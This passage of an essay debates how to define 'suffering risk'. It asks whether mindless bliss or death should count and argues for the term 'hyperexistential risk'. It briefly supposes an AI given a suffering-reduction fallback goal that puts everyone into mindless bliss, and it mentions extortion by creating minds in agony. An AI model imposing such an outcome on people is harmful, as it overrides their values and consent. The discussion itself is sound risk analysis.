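The newer definition might not count the suffering of the 10¹⁹ workers. If there is a one in a thousand chance of a future with 10³⁰ severe sufferers, that possibility alone adds 10²⁷ to the expected number, which is a hundred million times the number of workers. The workers' suffering would far exceed anything in human history but still be insignificant compared with the expected total. Gloor's comment suggests that this is partly the point of the new definition, which reserves the term for risks large enough to be a priority for people who care most about suffering.

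Suffering could also come from outside the blissful civilisation. Sotala and Gloor discuss Carl Shulman's argument that advanced civilisations might turn some of their resources into matter designed to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. Others might do the same with suffering, but since more people want happiness than misery, even a slight bias towards kindness could result in far more happiness than suffering. Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes net suffering less likely, but they add that the same technology would let one civilisation threaten another by creating minds in agony, and that the threat would work best against those who care about suffering.

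### Whether to widen the term

One participant in the discussion of *Mini map of s-risks* argues that if we define suffering only by pain, wireheading starts to look like a good solution and non-existence looks preferable far too often. This participant would define suffering by people's values and choices instead. If asked to name the worst outcome they can think of, many people would describe something other than pain. Under that definition, mindless bliss would be a form of suffering for someone whose worst outcome is the surgeon's chair.

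Popular explanations sometimes implicitly widen the term. *S-risks fates worse than extinction* (2024) introduces s-risks as risks that would affect more beings than extinction would and make their lives worse than non-existence. Anyone who thinks mindless bliss is worse than death could reasonably conclude from this that mindless bliss is an s-risk.

A practical argument for the wider meaning is that people who dread permanent bliss and people who dread permanent torture both fear that humanity will get stuck in a state worse than extinction. Some precautions would help with both. As a toy example, Daniel mentions an AI that shuts itself down after 1,000 years unless someone decides otherwise. This would do little to prevent extinction, but it would end a long-lasting s-risk, and it would end the bliss too.

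Other precautions would help with only one of the two outcomes. Sotala and Gloor suggest giving AI systems a simple fallback goal in case their main goals prove unsafe. They warn that a fallback goal of reducing suffering would invite extortion. Such a goal could also lead the AI to put everyone in mindless bliss, which the other group in the alliance wants to avoid.

If mindless bliss counted as an s-risk, work on s-risks would also lose some supporters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, one reason to work on s-risks is that severe suffering is bad on most moral views, even though those views differ on what is good. They also differ on mindless bliss. A hedonist may think that a universe full of it would be the best possible future, and could hardly join a campaign to prevent it. Some people who now work on suffering might lose interest as well. A commenter on *Why are we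 so complacent about AI hell* says that s-risks can be understood in a way that makes suffering less central, but that this would, if anything, make the commenter less motivated to work on them.

If suffering is defined by values, death also counts as suffering, because most people value being alive. *Mini map of s-risks* accordingly lists death and non-existence as forms of suffering. But then every extinction risk is also a suffering risk, and the term no longer describes a distinct kind of risk. Another participant objects that never having existed can't be a form of suffering, and that a term broadened that far "loses most of its value". The wider definition also wouldn't help the woman choose between the chair and a painless death, since she might "suffer" either way.

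Some researchers would prefer a narrower definition. In *Question about terminology for lesser x-risks and s-risks*, someone who has done research on reducing s-risks says they have no perfectly clear definition, but they generally use the term only when astronomical suffering makes the value of the whole future negative. By that standard, the blissful world with 10¹⁹ suffering workers isn't an s-risk if the bliss outweighs their suffering. The researcher would call a smaller amount of suffering a "catastrophic suffering risk".

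It is better to keep "suffering risk" for suffering and use "hyperexistential risk" for anything worse than death. People who dread permanent bliss can then call it a hyperexistential risk without claiming that blissful people are suffering, which sounds absurd to anyone who hasn't accepted an unusual definition of suffering. They still have to persuade hedonists that permanent bliss is worse than death.
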